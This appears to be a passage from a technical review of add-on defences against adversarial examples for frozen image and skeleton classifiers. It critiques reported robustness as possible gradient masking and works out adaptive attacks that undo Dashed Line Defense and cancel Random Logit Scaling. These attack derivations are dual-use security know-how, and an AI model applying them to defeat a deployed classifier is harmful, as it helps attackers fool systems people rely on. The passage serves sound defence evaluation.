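In *Advancing Adversarial Robustness Through Adversarial Logit Update*, Xuan, Zhu and Li (2024) clean the image, run the base model on the original and cleaned versions, and predict the class whose logit rose the most after cleaning. This rule, Adversarial Logit Update (ALU), relies on the observation that the true class's logit fell the most in 99.69% of successful attacks on CIFAR-10.

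The cat photograph's attacked logits are 2.6 for cat, 3.4 for dog and −0.4 for truck. If the clean-up undoes only part of the attack, it might give 3.0, 3.2 and −0.5. The ordinary rule would still pick "dog". The logits changed by +0.4, −0.2 and −0.1, so ALU would pick "cat", whose logit rose the most.

A variational autoencoder (VAE), a network trained on clean images to turn a short code into a picture, cleans the input. For each input, the system adjusts the code step by step until the picture resembles the input. The VAE was not trained on adversarial noise, so ideally it rebuilds the content and leaves out the noise. ALU would go wrong on clean images, so the system applies it only if rebuilding changes the logits by more than it does for 99.5% of clean training images. Otherwise the system uses the rebuilt image's logits in the normal way.

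The defender needs only the input and the base model's logits for two images, without access to gradients or inner layers. But the clean-up is slow, taking 166 seconds instead of 6.9 for 10,000 small images with 200 steps. It also blurs the images, and clean accuracy on a normally trained CIFAR-10 classifier fell from 93.85% to 79.34%.

In return, accuracy on that classifier rose from 0% to 64.52% under PGD and to 72.03% under AutoAttack. Xuan and colleagues computed the attack's gradients through both the VAE and the classifier, a more serious test than Li and colleagues ran. But AutoAttack includes improved versions of PGD, so accuracy should not be higher under AutoAttack than under PGD. With an adversarially trained base model, accuracy was even higher under PGD (96.87%) than on clean images (86.50%), which is stranger still. Xuan and colleagues attribute this to the design of ALU, because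 an attack lowers the true class's score even on images the classifier would have got wrong anyway, and the comparison then reveals the true class. This is label leaking again, and an attacker can avoid it by leaving the image unchanged.

The rule also fails if the attack raises the wrong class's logit a lot without lowering the true one's. Xuan and colleagues say that such attacks are possible but slower and less successful. They also concede that ALU on a pre-trained classifier is vulnerable to an attack that skips the VAE when computing gradients and averages over randomness. They propose feeding the classifier the VAE's internal values instead of an image, but this requires changing the classifier, which isn't possible when the base model is frozen.

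Morimoto, Morita and Ono (2026), in *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities*, correct labels by changing the input. They attack the suspicious image a second time, lowering the score of its current class until the label changes. This needs no training, but it does need gradients from the base model. It also needs a separate detector, because it would give a correctly classified clean image a wrong label. The second attack works best when the first one stopped just past the decision boundary. If the first went well beyond it, the next label may not be the original one.

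## How robust is a small residual head added by a skip connection?

Li and colleagues tested their correction head only against attacks on the base model. Wang and Diao also attacked the combined model when they tested Bayesian Boundary Correction (BBC), which adds a few tiny heads to a frozen classifier through a skip connection. On CIFAR-10, BBC lowered clean accuracy from 96.2% to 94.7%, and the defended classifier was right on 93.9% of images after 20 steps of PGD with a budget of 8/255. For comparison, Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network had 46% accuracy against the strongest attacks.

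A few tiny heads probably can't do twice as well, since the variants that Wang and Diao built to withstand AutoAttack kept at most 15.5% accuracy.

### Five heads and one average

BBC began as a defence for skeleton-based action recognition, in which a classifier receives the positions of a person's joints over time and decides whether the person is, say, kicking or throwing. Wang, Diao and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Black-box Skeleton-based Human Activity Classifiers*, called this version BEAT. The image version followed in June 2023, and Wang and Diao last revised it in June 2024. Both versions use the same kind of head. In the letters used so far, head number i gives

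g_i(x) = f(x) + h_i(f(x))

and the defended classifier averages the probabilities from five such heads:

p(y | x) = 1/5 · Σ softmax(g_i(x))_y

Each h_i consists of two fully connected layers, which in BEAT are as wide as the number of classes. With ten classes, such a head has 220 weights, so five heads have 1,100. Li and colleagues' head for ImageNet has about 20 million weights.

The reason for using several heads is Bayesian. Many decision boundaries classify the training data equally well, but each resists some attacks and fails against others, so an average over many boundaries should be harder to attack than any single one. A fully Bayesian network would draw all its weights at random, in proportion to how probable they are given the data, and average the predictions of many draws. Wang and colleagues considered this far too slow for classifiers with millions of weights, so they freeze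 the base model and draw only the weights of the heads.

The five sets of weights are fixed after training, so the defended classifier is a deterministic function of the base model's logits. The limits from logit matching therefore apply to it, however the heads were chosen.

### The training objective

Ordinary training models the probability of a label given an input. Wang and Diao model the clean input x, an attacked version x′ and the label y together:

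p(x, x′, y) = exp( g_y(x) + g_y(x′) − λ · d(x, x′) ) / Z

Here d measures the distance between the two inputs, λ sets how much that distance matters, and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. A pair of inputs gets a high probability if the correct class has a high logit on both and the two are close together. The distance depends on the type of data. For skeletons, it compares bone lengths and the position, velocity and acceleration of every joint.

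The logarithm of this probability splits into three terms:

log p(x, x′, y) = log p(y | x) + log p(x) + log p(x′ | x, y)

The first term is the usual classification objective. The second treats the classifier as an energy-based model, whose logits also measure how plausible an input is, and rewards higher logits on real data than on data the model generates. The third covers attacked inputs.

For each batch of data, the BEAT training loop updates the heads one at a time:

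1. It computes the gradient of the cross-entropy loss on the batch.
2. It starts from random noise and takes ten steps towards inputs that the model finds plausible, adding a little fresh noise at each step. The gap between the logits on the real batch and on these generated inputs gives the second gradient.
3. It perturbs the batch slightly and takes ten noisy steps along the gradient of log p(x′ | x, y), which produces the attacked inputs. These give the third gradient.
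4. It adds the three gradients, by default with weights 1, 0.3 and 0.1, and updates the head for 30 steps. The update rule, a form of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, adds noise so that the weights keep moving among good solutions and don't settle on one.

Steps 2 and 3 need gradients through the base model, but its weights stay the same.

The third step differs from adversarial training in the direction it moves the input. PGD changes the input to raise the loss, which usually lowers the correct class's score. BEAT's steps increase log p(x′ | x, y), which equals g_y(x′) − λ · d(x, x′). Apart from the noise, they therefore move x′ towards inputs on which the classifier gives the correct class a higher score. The heads train on inputs near the clean ones, but these aren't the worst inputs an attacker could find.

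The third term also rewards a high raw logit for the correct class but does not hold down the other logits or limit the overall scale, so a head can satisfy it by making the logits large. Large logits can wipe out the gradient of the cross-entropy loss without making any prediction more robust, as happened when the cat photograph's logits were multiplied by 100. This is a conjecture about the cause, but it would explain much of what the experiments found.

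### Results on skeletons

Wang and colleagues tested BEAT on three datasets and four base models. The main attack was SMART, a white-box attack designed for skeletons, which they ran for 1,000 steps on the complete model, heads included. These are the results on NTU60, a dataset of about 57,000 recordings in 60 classes, in percent:

| base model | clean accuracy, no heads | clean accuracy, with heads | SMART success, no heads | SMART success, with heads |
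|---|---|---|---|---|
| ST-GCN | 76.8 | 76.5 | 100 | 63.0 |
| CTR-GCN | 82.9 | 82.8 | 100 | 73.2 |
| SGN | 86.2 | 86.1 | 100 | 40.1 |
| MS-G3D | 89.4 | 88.8 | 99.7 | 32.3 |

Three kinds of adversarial training did worse. SMART succeeded against each of them on at least 99.9% of inputs, and their clean accuracy was mostly several points lower. Wang and colleagues concluded that BEAT removes the tradeoff between accuracy and robustness. Training ST-GCN on NTU60 took 8 hours with BEAT, compared with 20 to 29 hours with adversarial training.

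The comparison has a weakness. The adversarially trained models saw only 20-step attacks during training, because longer ones would have taken too much computation. They resisted short attacks to some extent and then collapsed as the number of steps grew, so the long attacks revealed a real failure. But a long attack is informative only if the gradient gives the attacker a useful direction, and the experiments on BEAT give reasons to doubt that it does.

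### What AutoAttack found

On images, Wang and Diao found AutoAttack difficult to defend against with the settings that had worked well against PGD, so they built two variants for it.

The first adds random noise to the input. With one noise setting, robust accuracy was 6.3% and clean accuracy 91.5%. With another, they were 13.3% and 85.2%. The defender therefore loses about five and eleven points of clean accuracy, respectively, and still gets most attacked images wrong. If an attacker could copy logits exactly, the limits on robust accuracy would be 8.5% and 14.8%. The measured values are a little lower, though this may be a coincidence, and the limits don't strictly apply when there is noise. Noise also makes each gradient less reliable, so an attack that averages over more draws might lower robust accuracy further.

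The second variant uses a different base model, an energy-based classifier trained to model the inputs as well as the labels. With this model, robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 5.5% to 15.5%, the better result of the two variants. But this variant is of little use to someone whose vendor has already trained the model in the ordinary way.

Wang and Diao deserve credit for publishing these numbers. The remaining dispute is about what the 93.9% under PGD means. BBC may be robust to a class of weaker attacks and fail only against unusually strong ones. Or the heads may mask the gradient, in which case the 93.9% is almost no evidence of robustness.

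### The case against gradient masking

Wang and Diao argue that BBC does not rely on masked gradients. They base their tests on the warning signs that Athalye and colleagues listed. They compare one-step attacks with iterative ones, increase the perturbation budget, and average gradients in case the attacker needs a more stable direction. They take the results as evidence that the attacks work normally.

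In BEAT's version of the last test, Wang and colleagues adapted SMART so that each step averages the gradient over several randomly interpolated inputs. This changed SMART's success rate by between −0.1 and +3.5 points. On NTU60 with ST-GCN, for example, the rate rose from 63.0% to 63.2%.

Averaging the gradients shows that noise isn't the problem, but the five heads don't change from one prediction to the next, so there was no randomness to cancel. If the gradients are close to zero because the heads flatten the loss around each input, their average will also be close to zero.

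BBC does not pass every item, and even passing them all would be weak evidence against gradient masking, since Popovic and colleagues found defences that mask gradients without showing any of the listed signs.

### The signs that point to masking

BBC kept 85.4% accuracy under AutoAttack's APGD-CE attack and 44.8% under its Square attack. APGD-CE uses the full gradient and Square uses only the scores, so APGD-CE should lower accuracy at least as much, but it left accuracy about 40 points higher. The Square result alone also shows that true robust accuracy in that test was at most 44.8%.

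The comparison between one-step and iterative attacks also leaves some doubt about the defense's robustness. With VGG-16 as the base model, Wang and Diao report 90.5% accuracy under FGSM, which takes a single gradient step, and 92.5% under ordinary PGD, which takes many, in a separate experiment. The two experiments may have used different perturbation budgets. If they used the same one, FGSM did more damage than PGD, which Athalye and colleagues list as a sign of obfuscated gradients.

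Accuracy under APGD was 15.9% with one head and 88.7% with five. An average of several models can be more robust than each of them, but a 73-point increase from adding four tiny networks that take the same ten numbers as input needs an explanation. Wang and Diao find that the gradient shrinks towards zero as they add heads.

BEAT shows the same pattern on NTU60 with SGN as the base model:

| number of heads | clean accuracy (%) | SMART success (%) |
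|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.9 | 96.4 |
| 3 | 85.7 | 57.1 |
| 5 | 86.1 | 40.1 |
| 7 | 86.0 | 27.4 |

Wang and colleagues attribute BEAT's robustness to vanishing gradients. They took one frame from each of 500 test recordings and plotted all 37,500 components of the averaged loss gradient. With more heads, more of the components fell below 10⁻¹⁰. Athalye and colleagues, however, treat vanishing gradients as a form of gradient masking. A gradient near zero means that very small changes to the input hardly change the loss, but changes as large as the perturbation budget allows may still affect it substantially.

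### Where the gradient disappears

The chain rule narrows down the cause. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input is

∇L = Jᵀ v

where J is the Jacobian of the base model and v is the gradient of the loss with respect to the base model's logits. On CIFAR-10, v has ten entries. The heads can't change J, since the base model is frozen, and J clearly carries enough information for an attack, because PGD reduces the undefended classifier to 0%. If ∇L is close to zero, the likely reason is that v is.

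With a single head, v has a simple form:

v = (I + H)ᵀ (p − e_y)

H is the Jacobian of the head, p is the vector of predicted probabilities, and e_y is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. v can vanish in two obvious ways. Very large logits can make the classifier so confident that p almost equals e_y. The head can also cancel the skip connection, with H close to −I, so that the output hardly reacts to small changes in the logits. With five heads, v can also vanish because their individual gradients can cancel each other out.

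None of this does much to stop an attacker who knows the design. They can replace v with their own ten numbers, such as +1 for "dog" and −1 for "cat". The resulting step moves the base model's logits from cat towards dog, and the attacker then checks whether the defended classifier also switches to dog. This amounts to attacking the base model and transferring the result to the defended one.

### Attacking the skeleton models without the heads

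The group behind BEAT has published a similar experiment, though for a different purpose. *TASAR* (Diao, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studies transfer attacks on skeleton-based recognition. Several attacks were used to create adversarial recordings on undefended models, and the recordings were then tried on other models, including ones defended with BEAT. In some tests, the undefended model had the same architecture as the base model under the heads. If it was also the same trained network, the recordings were created on the defended model with its heads removed.

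The table compares these transfer attacks with the direct attacks that Wang and colleagues ran on the complete model. MI-FGSM is the version of PGD with momentum that Li and colleagues called MIM. All numbers are success rates against BEAT in percent:

| dataset and base model | SMART, direct | SMART, transferred | MI-FGSM, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| HDM05, ST-GCN | 61.5 | 80.1 | 96.5 |
| HDM05, MS-G3D | 20.2 | 82.4 | 100 |
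| NTU60, ST-GCN | 63.0 | 74.0 | 95.8 |
| NTU60, MS-G3D | 32.3 | 79.7 | 97.5 |

In all four rows, SMART did better when it ran without using the heads. The direct and transferred attacks come from different papers, however. Diao and colleagues ran the transferred attack for 200 steps and limited each coordinate to a change of 0.01, whereas the direct attack ran for 1,000 steps under SMART's default settings. The gap in any one row could therefore partly reflect the size of the changes. But a difference in settings seems unlikely to explain MI-FGSM's success rate of at least 95.8% in every row.

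The heads repaired a few errors. On NTU60, they reduced SMART's success rate against ST-GCN from 93.3% to 74.0%. They reduced MI-FGSM's success rate from 100% to 95.8% against ST-GCN and to 97.5% against MS-G3D.

BEAT's appendix contains a smaller example that needs no comparison between papers. Wang and colleagues created adversarial recordings on 2s-AGCN, whose architecture differs from all four base models', and tested them on NTU60. The recordings almost never fooled three of the base models, even without a defence, so Wang and colleagues decided that transfer attacks were too unreliable for evaluation. On the fourth, SGN, the recordings fooled the undefended classifier 74.1% of the time and the defended one 70.1% of the time. The direct attack fooled the same defended model 40.1% of the time. An attacker who had never seen SGN therefore did much better than one who had all its weights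 and the heads, which is another item on Athalye and colleagues' list.

Models trained with TRADES, a form of adversarial training, held up much better in the transfer tests, where MI-FGSM fooled them at most 23.4% of the time. But SMART, run directly on the same kinds of model, succeeded almost every time on NTU60 and 56% to 79% of the time on HDM05, so they aren't robust. Adversarial training produces a different network, so errors found on an ordinary one often don't carry over. Adding a head keeps the old network and nearly all of its errors.

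Results are similar for label-only attacks. BASAR, which sees only the predicted class, can always find an adversarial recording if it may change the motion enough, so the useful measure is the size of the change. On NTU60, the defence raised the average joint displacement from 0.03 to 0.05 for ST-GCN, but it stayed at 0.09 for MS-G3D. The defence made the attack slightly harder, and in some cases the distorted motion became easier for a person to notice. But Wang and colleagues retrained the heads with different settings for this test, including a weight ten times larger on the attacked inputs, whereas a real system would have to use one set of heads against every attacker.

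### The same head as an attacker's tool

Diao and colleagues' own attack, also called TASAR, uses the same kind of head. The attacker takes an undefended model, adds three heads through skip connections, trains only the heads, and follows the gradient of the whole ensemble while adding random noise to the heads' weights. This smooths the loss, and the adversarial recordings transfer better to unknown models. These heads are also tiny, adding about 12,000 weights to a model with 12.8 million.

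*Boosting Adversarial Transferability for Skeleton-based Action Recognition* (Diao, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a closely related attack with the same heads. The attack averaged a 45.5% transfer success rate on NTU60, compared with 9.8% for earlier attacks on skeletons.

TASAR bears on the dispute because the attack needs useful gradients and gets them. It fooled the undefended ST-GCN, the model it had added the heads to, 99.3% of the time on NTU60, so averaging over a few small heads doesn't by itself destroy the gradient. TASAR's heads learned only to classify clean data, whereas BEAT's also learned from the energy terms and attacked inputs. The training objective is therefore the more likely cause of BEAT's vanishing gradients, although the noise in TASAR's weights may also help keep its gradients useful.

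Other groups have kept working on attacks against skeleton models. *Bones of Contention* (2025) presents query-efficient attacks, and *Quality-Preserving Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Skeleton-based Human Action Recognition* (2026) presents attacks that preserve the quality of the motion. No one outside the original group seems to have re-evaluated BBC's results on images.

### The Bayesian theory behind the claim

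The idea that a vanishing gradient protects a Bayesian classifier predates Wang and colleagues' work. *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks* (2020) proves that the averaged gradient of a fully Bayesian network is zero in the limit of unlimited data. *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (2022) extends the analysis for infinitely wide networks and shows that the average can vanish even if every network in it is vulnerable.

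BBC is far from that limit because it draws five small heads on top of one fixed network, and all five inherit that network's weaknesses. The theorem also covers only attacks that follow the averaged gradient, but an attacker can follow the gradient of one head or of the base model, or use no gradient.

The experiments that seemed to support the theory have not survived. Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, went through the code of earlier papers that claimed Bayesian networks were robust. In one case, on handwritten digits, the reported accuracy under PGD was 97.0%. After Feng and colleagues had fixed the errors in the attack, it was 2.2%. They found three problems in that code:

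- It averaged the gradients of the individual networks, although it should have used the gradient of the averaged prediction's loss.
- Very large logits caused numerical overflow, which set the gradient to zero for many inputs.
- It applied the softmax function twice, which also distorts the gradient.

The first error is easy to make and applies directly to a defence with several heads. Let p_i be the probability that head i gives to the correct class, and L_i its cross-entropy loss. The gradient for the averaged prediction is then

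∇L = Σ w_i ∇L_i, where w_i = p_i / (p_1 + … + p_5)

Correct weighting gives most of the weight to heads that still assign the correct class a high probability, and little to heads the attack has already fooled. A plain average of the gradients weights every head equally, so the attack keeps optimizing against heads it has already fooled. Wang and colleagues plotted the gradient averaged over the heads, and they describe this average as the gradient available to an attacker of BEAT. If all five heads were saturated, every ∇L_i would be close to zero, and correct weighting wouldn't be enough. The attacker would then need a loss that ignores the scale of the logits, such as the DLR loss in AutoAttack.

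Feng and colleagues also trained their own Bayesian networks. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, these kept 4.2% to 5.3% accuracy under PGD, compared with 4.7% for an ordinary network. This doesn't test BBC, because their networks had no frozen part and weren't trained on attacked inputs, but it removes much of the reason to expect that sampling weights makes a classifier robust. Their advice includes checking that gradients don't vanish during the attack and, if the model still seems robust, attacking a few fixed samples of the weights. For BBC, that would mean creating adversarial images against a single head, which APGD can do fairly easily, and testing them on all five.

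Adv-BNN, one of the defences to which Wang and Diao compare BBC, had similar trouble. It combines a Bayesian network with adversarial training. *Comment on Adv-BNN* (2019) reports that it lost its advantage over an ordinary adversarially trained network once the attack accounted for its randomness and the ordinary network had better settings. Training the Bayesian network against the better attack did make it more robust than both the original Adv-BNN and the ordinary network, so the Bayesian part may add some robustness when all the weights can learn.

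### Why better training might not help

Wang and Diao attribute the weak results to the base model's features. They argue that these features are intrinsically vulnerable because the model was trained only on clean data, and that adding heads afterwards doesn't change them. This fits the experiments with transferred attacks, where the heads failed to correct most of the base model's errors. It also fits the gain from using an energy-based base model, whose features come from a different kind of training.

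They also trained heads of the same kind with TRADES, which penalises the classifier when its prediction on an attacked input differs from its prediction on the clean one. These heads reached only 3.9% accuracy under PGD with averaged gradients. This seems more likely to come from the limited information the heads receive than from BBC's objective being far better than TRADES. TRADES trains on inputs that an attacker has made as harmful as possible, and ten logits from a normally trained network may not contain enough information to classify those inputs correctly. If so, PGD can measure the resulting failure of the TRADES heads, while only other attacks reveal the failure of BBC's heads.

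In the one comparison Wang and colleagues ran, with ST-GCN on HDM05, heads that received the base model's inner features did no better than heads that received its logits. Clean accuracy was 92.8% with the inner features and 93.0% with the logits, and SMART's success rate was 61.6% and 61.5%, respectively. The inner features also came from training on clean data, so the result is what the explanation predicts. But SMART attacked the complete model in both cases, and masked gradients could have hidden a difference.

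## Can altered scores stop an attacker who can only send queries?

A defender might stop a score-based attacker by returning scores that mislead the attacker's search, without repairing any of the base model's errors. Several add-ons do this, most of them fixed rules with no trained weights. They fit the formula for a logit-only head, g(x) = f(x) + h(f(x)), with the extra condition that the top class must not change. They are a good test of how much changing only the output can achieve.

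### The attacker's search

Square, one of the four attacks in AutoAttack, is a simple loop:

1. Change the colours in a randomly placed square of the image, within the perturbation budget.
2. Send the changed image to the service and compute the margin from the scores.
3. Keep the change if the margin is lower than the best one so far. Otherwise discard it.
4. Repeat until the margin is negative or the queries run out. The squares get smaller as the search goes on.

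Suppose the cat photograph starts with a margin of 1.8. If the first square lowers the margin to 1.7, the attacker keeps that square. If the next square raises it to 1.75, the attacker drops that one. The attacker makes every decision by comparing two margins. Other score-based attacks also depend on margins, because they estimate a slope from the margins of two nearby images.

The loop works very well on an undefended classifier. Chen and colleagues ran the Square attack on a CIFAR-10 model with perturbations of up to 8/255. Accuracy fell from 94.8% to 39.4% within 100 queries and to 0.09% within 2,500.

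### Reversing the slope

Chen and colleagues' defence, Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA), divides the possible margins into intervals of length 6 and misreports how the margin changes inside each one. Call the true margin M, the returned margin M′ and the midpoint of the interval c, so that c is 3 for any margin between 0 and 6. AAA has two versions:

linear: M′ = c − (M − c)

sine: M′ = M − 4.2 · sin(π · (1 − (M − c)/3))

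AAA then adjusts the logits in 100 small optimisation steps. The steps bring the margin close to M′ and the top class's probability close to a calibrated value, meaning one that matches how often the classifier is right. This is what the two formulas give:

| true margin | returned by AAA-linear | returned by AAA-sine |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 4 | 5.6 |
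| 1 | 5 | 4.6 |

When an attacker lowers the true margin from 5 to 4, the margin AAA-linear returns rises from 1 to 2, so the attacker discards a change that was working. Lowering the true margin reduces the returned one only when the true margin drops into the next interval.

On the CIFAR-10 model, AAA-linear kept 80.6% accuracy after 2,500 queries from the Square attack. An adversarially trained model kept 67.4%, and its clean accuracy was almost eight points lower. AAA left clean accuracy essentially unchanged and made the probabilities slightly better calibrated.

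An attacker can exploit AAA-linear by keeping the changes that raise the returned margin. When Chen and colleagues tried this, accuracy after 100 queries fell from 81.4% to 57.3%. To counter this attack, they designed AAA-sine, whose slope is reversed in the middle of each interval and correct near the ends. In the same test, its accuracy fell only from 78.3% to 76.4%. They also tried searching in both directions at once, which did no better against AAA-sine.

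These adaptive attacks ran for only 100 queries, while the ordinary attack ran for 2,500. A search that has to find the right direction needs more queries than one that starts with it, so 100 queries was a weak test.

### Switching direction when stuck

Two groups published the same stronger attack in 2026. The attacker starts with the ordinary loop. When no proposal has lowered the returned margin for a while, the attacker keeps proposals that raise it instead, then switches back when that stops working.

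Against AAA-sine, the ordinary loop gets stuck at a true margin of about 4.3, where the returned margin has a local minimum. The returned margin then rises as the true margin falls to about 1.7, so an attacker can get past this point by switching to maximising the returned margin. After the attacker switches back to minimising, both margins fall together to zero. While maximising, the attacker may instead move back towards a true margin of 6, which probably explains some of the extra queries.

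Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, tested this on 1,000 ImageNet photographs that the base models classified correctly, with a perturbation budget of 0.05 (12.75/255) and 2,500 queries. Their attack switched direction after 23 failed proposals. On the RegNet-Y classifier, AAA-sine's accuracy fell from 61.7% under the ordinary Square attack to 41.5% under the switching attack, and AAA-linear's fell from 79.9% to 17.5%.

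Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026) call their version the Pendulum attack in *Random Logit Scaling*. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, with the same budget, it raised the success rate against AAA-sine from 45.8% to 81.4%. The successful attacks took 2,946 queries on average, while Square needs about 115 on the undefended model. AAA therefore forced the attacker to use roughly 25 times as many queries, which may deter some attackers, but it protected less than a fifth of the images.

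### Dashed Line Defense

Fu and colleagues published their own defence in February 2026. They argue that a smooth curve will always have stretches where the attacker can find a reliable direction, so they break the curve into tiny pieces. Let b be the lower end of the interval that contains M. The defence returns one of two values:

upper branch: M′ = b + hτ + (1 − h)(M − b)

lower branch: M′ = b + hτ − h(M − b)

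Here τ is the interval length and h sets where the two branches meet. With the default settings, τ = 6 and h = 0.3, a true margin M between 0 and 6 becomes either 1.8 + 0.7M or 1.8 − 0.3M, depending on which stripe M falls in. The stripes are 0.12 wide and alternate between the two branches. The defence changes only the top class's score to produce the new margin.

Suppose the search has reached a true margin of 3.0, which is in an upper stripe, so the returned margin is 3.9. The next proposal lowers the true margin to 2.8, which is in a lower stripe and returns 0.96, so the attacker keeps it. The search is now trapped, because true margins of 2.5 and 2.3 would return 3.55 and 1.11, and the attacker would reject both. A true margin of 4 would return 0.6, so the attacker would accept it and move further from the decision boundary. Maximising the returned margin instead doesn't help much, because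 that search tends to end up in the upper stripes, where a higher returned margin means a higher true one.

Fu and colleagues also prove a bound for a randomised version, which picks the upper branch with probability p. If every proposal changes the true margin by less than s, and the search starts at a margin of at least τ, the ordinary loop succeeds with probability at most

p^⌊(τ − s)/s⌋

even with unlimited queries. For p = 0.5, τ = 6 and s = 0.5, that is about 0.05%. In the experiments, ordinary Square succeeded against the default version on 23.6% of the RegNet-Y images. The two versions performed almost identically in these tests, so the bound's conditions probably fail for many real images. Some may start with a smaller margin, and large squares can change the margin a lot in one step. The bound also covers only an attacker who follows the ordinary loop.

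### How strong were the adaptive attacks?

Fu and colleagues tried four search rules. Besides ordinary Square and direction switching, they tried keeping bad proposals half of the time, and simulated annealing, which accepts bad proposals often at first and rarely later. These are the accuracies on RegNet-Y, in percent:

| search rule | undefended | AAA-sine | Dashed Line Defense |
|---|---|---|---|
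| ordinary Square | 3.1 | 61.7 | 76.4 |
| switching direction | 6.9 | 41.5 | 77.7 |
| keeping half of the bad proposals | 32.4 | 62.1 | 69.4 |
| simulated annealing | 61.5 | 62.6 | 66.3 |

Simulated annealing was the strongest attack on the new defence for all three base models, reducing accuracy to 60.9% for WideResNet-50, 66.3% for RegNet-Y and 81.4% for MaxViT-T. Fu and colleagues present these as the worst cases and conclude that their defence resists attacks better than AAA.

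But simulated annealing is a very weak attack. It left the undefended RegNet-Y at 61.5%, while ordinary Square reduced it to 3.1%. It left the other two undefended models at 58.1% and 78.0%, so the defence added only three to five points under the attack that hurt the defence most. In the appendix, which limits the Euclidean length of the change instead, the defended MaxViT-T scored 81.5% and the undefended one 81.6%. The attack's settings are a likely reason for its weakness. The starting temperature is 25, so the search accepts a proposal that raises the margin by 1 about 96% of the time and begins as little more than a random walk.

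These results show that the defence withstands direction switching. They say little about an attack designed for its own formula.

### What the dashed line still reveals

Such an attack is easy to derive, though Fu and colleagues tested nothing like it in their main experiments or appendices. They write that the attacker can't tell which branch a returned margin came from. But in every interval the lower branch only produces values up to b + hτ, and the upper branch only produces values from there up. The returned margin therefore identifies both the interval and the branch, and the attacker can undo the formula:

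if M′ − b < hτ: M = b + (hτ − (M′ − b)) / h

otherwise: M = b + (M′ − b − hτ) / (1 − h)

With the default settings, a returned margin of 0.96 is below 1.8, so the true margin is (1.8 − 0.96)/0.3 = 2.8. A returned margin of 3.9 gives (3.9 − 1.8)/0.7 = 3.0. The attacker recovers both margins exactly, with one query per image and without knowing where the stripes are.

An attacker who does this can run ordinary Square on the recovered margins and make the same decisions as on the undefended model, which would bring RegNet-Y back to about 3.1%. The attacker needs τ and h, which a defender could keep secret. But the attacker could try several values and look for the ones that make the recovered margin change smoothly as the image changes gradually.

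(AAA-linear has nearly the same problem, since applying its formula a second time gives back the true margin, apart from small errors from the calibration step. AAA-sine is harder to undo because up to three true margins can give the same returned one.)

The defence also leaks information through the other classes' scores, which it doesn't change. For the cat photograph, the attacker still sees the true logits for "dog" and "truck" and can look for changes that raise "dog" relative to "truck". If the service returns probabilities, the ratio between those two classes gives the same information. This is a weaker guide than the margin because it omits the cat's score, but it doesn't require knowing τ or h. The attack is inferred from the defence's design, and nobody seems to have tested it. A defender could close this leak by altering all the scores.

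Fu and colleagues chose fixed stripes as the default because, as they point out, randomising the branches would weaken the defence. The attacker could repeat a query until two different values appear, and the larger one is always on the upper branch, which rises with the true margin. They calculate that this takes five queries on average when p = 0.5, but the correct number is three, because the first value takes one query and the other takes two more on average.

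### Random Logit Scaling

Dashtbani and colleagues took the opposite approach in July 2026 and made every answer random. Their defence, Random Logit Scaling, multiplies all the logits by a number m that it draws afresh for each query:

z′ = m · z, with m uniform between 0.5 and 10 (or up to 1,000)

The defence multiplies the margin by a factor m that the attacker doesn't know, which leaves accuracy unchanged. Suppose a proposed change lowers the cat photograph's true margin from 1.8 to 1.7. If the defence draws m = 3 for the first query and m = 7 for the second, the returned margin rises from 5.4 to 11.9, and the attacker discards a change that helped.

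With a perturbation budget of 0.05 and up to 10,000 queries, the Square attack fooled an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier on every image. Random Logit Scaling reduced the success rate to 59.9% with the narrow range and 43.1% with the wide one. Many attacks still succeeded, partly because some squares fool the classifier before the search needs any guidance.

The obvious adaptive attack is expectation over transformation, which here means sending the same image several times and averaging the scores. In the main experiments, Dashtbani and colleagues averaged up to 10 queries per step, and the success rate reached 55.5% with the narrow range and 42.5% with the wide one. In their appendix, it reached 74.1% with the narrow range and 100 queries per step, and 75.7% with the wide range and 25 queries per step. They concede that an attacker can remove the randomness by repeating enough queries, but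 argue that this costs more and makes the attack easier to detect.

Averaging is also an inefficient way to remove this kind of noise. With the narrow range, the average of 25 draws of m is still typically off by about 10%, which can hide a small change in the margin.

### A ratio cancels the random factor

The defence multiplies every logit by the same m, so any ratio of two gaps between logits is free of it. The attacker can divide the margin by the gap between the highest and the third-highest logit. For the original cat photograph:

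m · (4.1 − 2.3) / (m · (4.1 + 0.5)) = 1.8 / 4.6 = 0.39

For the attacked version, whose logits are 2.6, 3.4 and −0.4, the ratio is −0.8/3.8 = −0.21. Neither value depends on m. The ratio is positive while the prediction is "cat" and negative once the prediction changes, so it can replace the margin in the Square loop without any averaging.

The DLR loss in AutoAttack cancels the scale in the same way. Dashtbani and colleagues argue that their defence works against score-based attacks in general because it corrupts the scores these attacks rely on. They tested six attacks and averaged over repeated queries, but no experiment in the paper or its appendices uses a loss that ignores the scale. This attack, too, is therefore derived but untested, and how many queries it needs is unknown. The search may be somewhat slower than on an undefended model, because the ratio can also fall when the third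 class's score drops, which doesn't bring the attacker any closer to an error. Dividing by the standard deviation of all the logits would also cancel m, and might work better with many classes.

The attack gets harder if the service returns probabilities instead of logits. Dashtbani and colleagues show that scaling raises the ratio of any two probabilities to the power m, so the attacker can still cancel m by dividing the logarithm of one ratio by the logarithm of another. But if m is 500, the probability of "dog" for the original cat photograph is about e^−900, which the computer rounds to zero. The attacker would have to repeat the query until a small m came up. A two-class spam filter that returns only probabilities gives the attacker just one ratio, so there is no second logarithm to divide by. In their threat model, however, the service returns the scaled logits, which is the easiest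 case for the attacker.

### A newer design that uses the base model's gradients

*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026), published in October, describes a third kind of defence. For each query, the defence searches for probabilities that are close to the true ones and keep the same top class, but make the slope an attacker would estimate point as far as possible from the true slope. It needs the gradients of the base model's logits with respect to the input, which a vendor's service rarely provides.

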